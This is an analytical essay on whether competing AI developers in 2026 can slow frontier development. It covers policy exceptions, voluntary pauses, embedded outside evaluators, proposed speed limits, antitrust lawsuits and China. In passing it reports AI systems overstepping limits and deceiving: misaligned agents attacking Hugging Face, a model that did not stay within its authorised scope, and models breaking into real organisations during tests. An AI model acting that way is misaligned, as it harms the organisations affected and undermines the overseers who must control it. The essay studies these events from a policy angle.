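Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In Armstrong's two-team race, too, the smaller the lead, the fewer precautions the leader can take without falling behind.

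The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

These exceptions need not be cynical, since a conditional cooperator behaves in a similar way. But when a tit-for-tat player stops helping a defector, the defector bears the loss. Matching a careless developer takes away its head start but leaves the public with the extra risk. If three developers each promise eight weeks of testing but may match any rival that does less, one of them can bring all three down to two weeks by cutting its own testing.

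In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they were doing so. OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes both companies. In July, employees of the leading developers signed an open letter that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, though Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes the statement to the companies.

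Former staff have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought such worries to a much wider public shortly before September's calls for a slowdown. But people who leave over safety are not typical of those who stay, and Kokotajlo doubts that anybody can scale AI safely, even without rivals.

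A lawsuit by California may eventually provide better evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, and that the company put growth and fast development before safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could ask for internal documents that outsiders have never seen.

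### What made developers stop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also slowed its wider development and paused work on its next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. In September it shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations after its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

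Competition did not prevent any of these decisions, which counts against the view that competing developers can never stop. But each decision came only after something had gone wrong. A developer that waits for an incident before slowing down is safe only if the first incident is survivable, as the one at Hugging Face was. The pauses also helped protect the companies themselves, since another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers.

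Before that summer, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as later saying that this had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. The size of the loss is Amodei's own estimate, but he did describe losing ground to competitors, which someone who believed in the race model would expect a developer to avoid.

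### Amodei's plan to slow down together

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

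He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
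2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Amodei accepted that this would need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day, but not necessarily for the same thing. Altman promised to match the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

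The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, which resembles Amodei's first step.

### How far the developers let evaluators in

By 15 October, Anthropic had given company computers and office space to six people from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two best-documented arrangements, using CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

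| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

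Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantial conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

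Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but says that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. That seems right. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, though only with METR. Its other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. Shortly before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, and Mills notes that some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

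Amodei would see OpenAI's programme as an example of a "race to the top", his term for developers copying each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks this works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's point that standards survive competition better when staff care about them and can see which firms are careful.

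The timing partly supports him. Altman made his pledge within hours of Anthropic's, so a rival's example probably mattered. But Altman was also facing public alarm about OpenAI's agents, and the company later linked its programme to the White House accord rather than to his pledge. The announcement, which everybody could see, seems to have been copied faster than the details of who may talk to whom.

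### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

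Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei describes the delay as an experiment. It restricts a use of new models that Musk's suggestion would not restrict.

If these measures are as Amodei describes them, they are stronger evidence against the race model than OpenAI's pauses are, because Anthropic chose to slow down before anything went wrong. Six weeks is also a real loss in a race where he says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would lose nearly half of it.

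The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration, though. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. At that speed, even a company that stopped completely for six weeks would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92, or about 77% more than it used to make in a year.

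Outsiders also can't check the delay. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks listed in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. The blog's author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing new models, including two on 9 November.

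A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could pause without falling further behind its main rival, and the pause would be weaker evidence of what it would do under heavier pressure.

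Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

### From pledges to laws

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build more capable AI, and block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Tech Trenches says he wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. A law would remove much of developers' excuse that their competitors won't stop, at least if those competitors are in the same country.

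Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. The two leading developers now both say they want limits, but Amodei's main speed limit would restrict how developers use a model after training it, while OpenAI's limits would restrict how capable a model could be.

At the end of November, Amodei's outline was still a proposal. Lotz reports that states have led AI regulation so far, and that politicians in Washington are arguing over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the essay's assumption that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job properly, which he says Amodei asserts without arguing for it. If developers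 don't yet know how to align a powerful AI, slowing down will help only if they use the time to find out.

### Who gains if everyone slows down

Several smaller developers say that a slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. David Bellamy estimates that his employer, the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argues that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the best model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of those with the most computing power, money and customers.

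Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, fears that the slowdown would force smaller companies to close or sell themselves to a leader. Even if the slowdown lasted only a few months, it could permanently leave fewer rivals to find faults in the leaders' models.

This objection is strong against a freeze but weaker against a limit that applies only to the leaders. A developer six months behind would stay six months behind if everyone stopped, but it would catch up in a year if the leaders went at half speed while it continued at full speed. Anthropic's 14-day rule is closer to a limit on the leaders, since it covers only models that advance the frontier. Small developers might still suffer if they had to pay for the same audits as companies with hundreds of times their revenue.

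Critics have also questioned the leaders' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its call in June. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the company winning the race should help set its pace. A self-interested proposal can still have good effects, just as a self-interested agent can be good. The objection is more serious if the company making the proposal also writes the details, because it could choose limits that hurt its rivals more than itself.

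### What antitrust law allows

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by showing good effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

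The legal risk therefore depends heavily on how an agreement works. If four developers agreed not to train a more capable model before July, a court might see a plain limit on output, and their concern for safety probably wouldn't be a defense. They would have a much better chance in court if they paid for joint safety research but each chose its own release dates. Outside evaluators pose less of a problem, because a developer can let them in without making any agreement with its rivals.

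The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and claimed that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini rely on the same principle in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action they filed in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They recognise the need to slow down for safety but object to the companies arranging it privately. They argue that the law doesn't let rival companies "decide among themselves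 that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

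However, publicly supporting an idea is not necessarily agreeing to carry it out. Companies may also act alike independently, and the Hugging Face attack gave each developer a reason to be more careful. Musk doubted that research would slow at all, which weakens the claim that he had agreed to slow it. The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may matter more to the case than the posts on X, depending on what the companies discussed.

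Amodei would like the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Existing law already protects joint research, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight. In their *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the industry's request for an exemption as "a ruse".

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would also reject a formal exemption. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for rules against competition. Many would instead welcome guidance such as a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop subscribers from suing, though. One expert preferred direct regulation of AI. That would avoid much of the difficulty, because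 developers obeying a legal speed limit would not need an agreement with each other.

### The argument from China

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit from it. Amodei's own figures make this objection hard to answer. He wants an extra year or two for safety research, but says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers alone stopped for a year, they would lose their whole lead. A rule that let smaller American developers catch up would also let Chinese developers catch up.

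Amodei proposes continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with its government. He says any agreement must be either strictly verifiable or so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, would go further and negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments could ensure that people stay in control.

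Chinese state media have criticized Amodei's first essay. China Daily compared his plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. These are predictable complaints from a rival, but Amodei does want to preserve America's lead. China therefore has little reason to accept his terms unless it also worries about losing control of its own AIs. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them contain an attack like the one on Hugging Face but doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.
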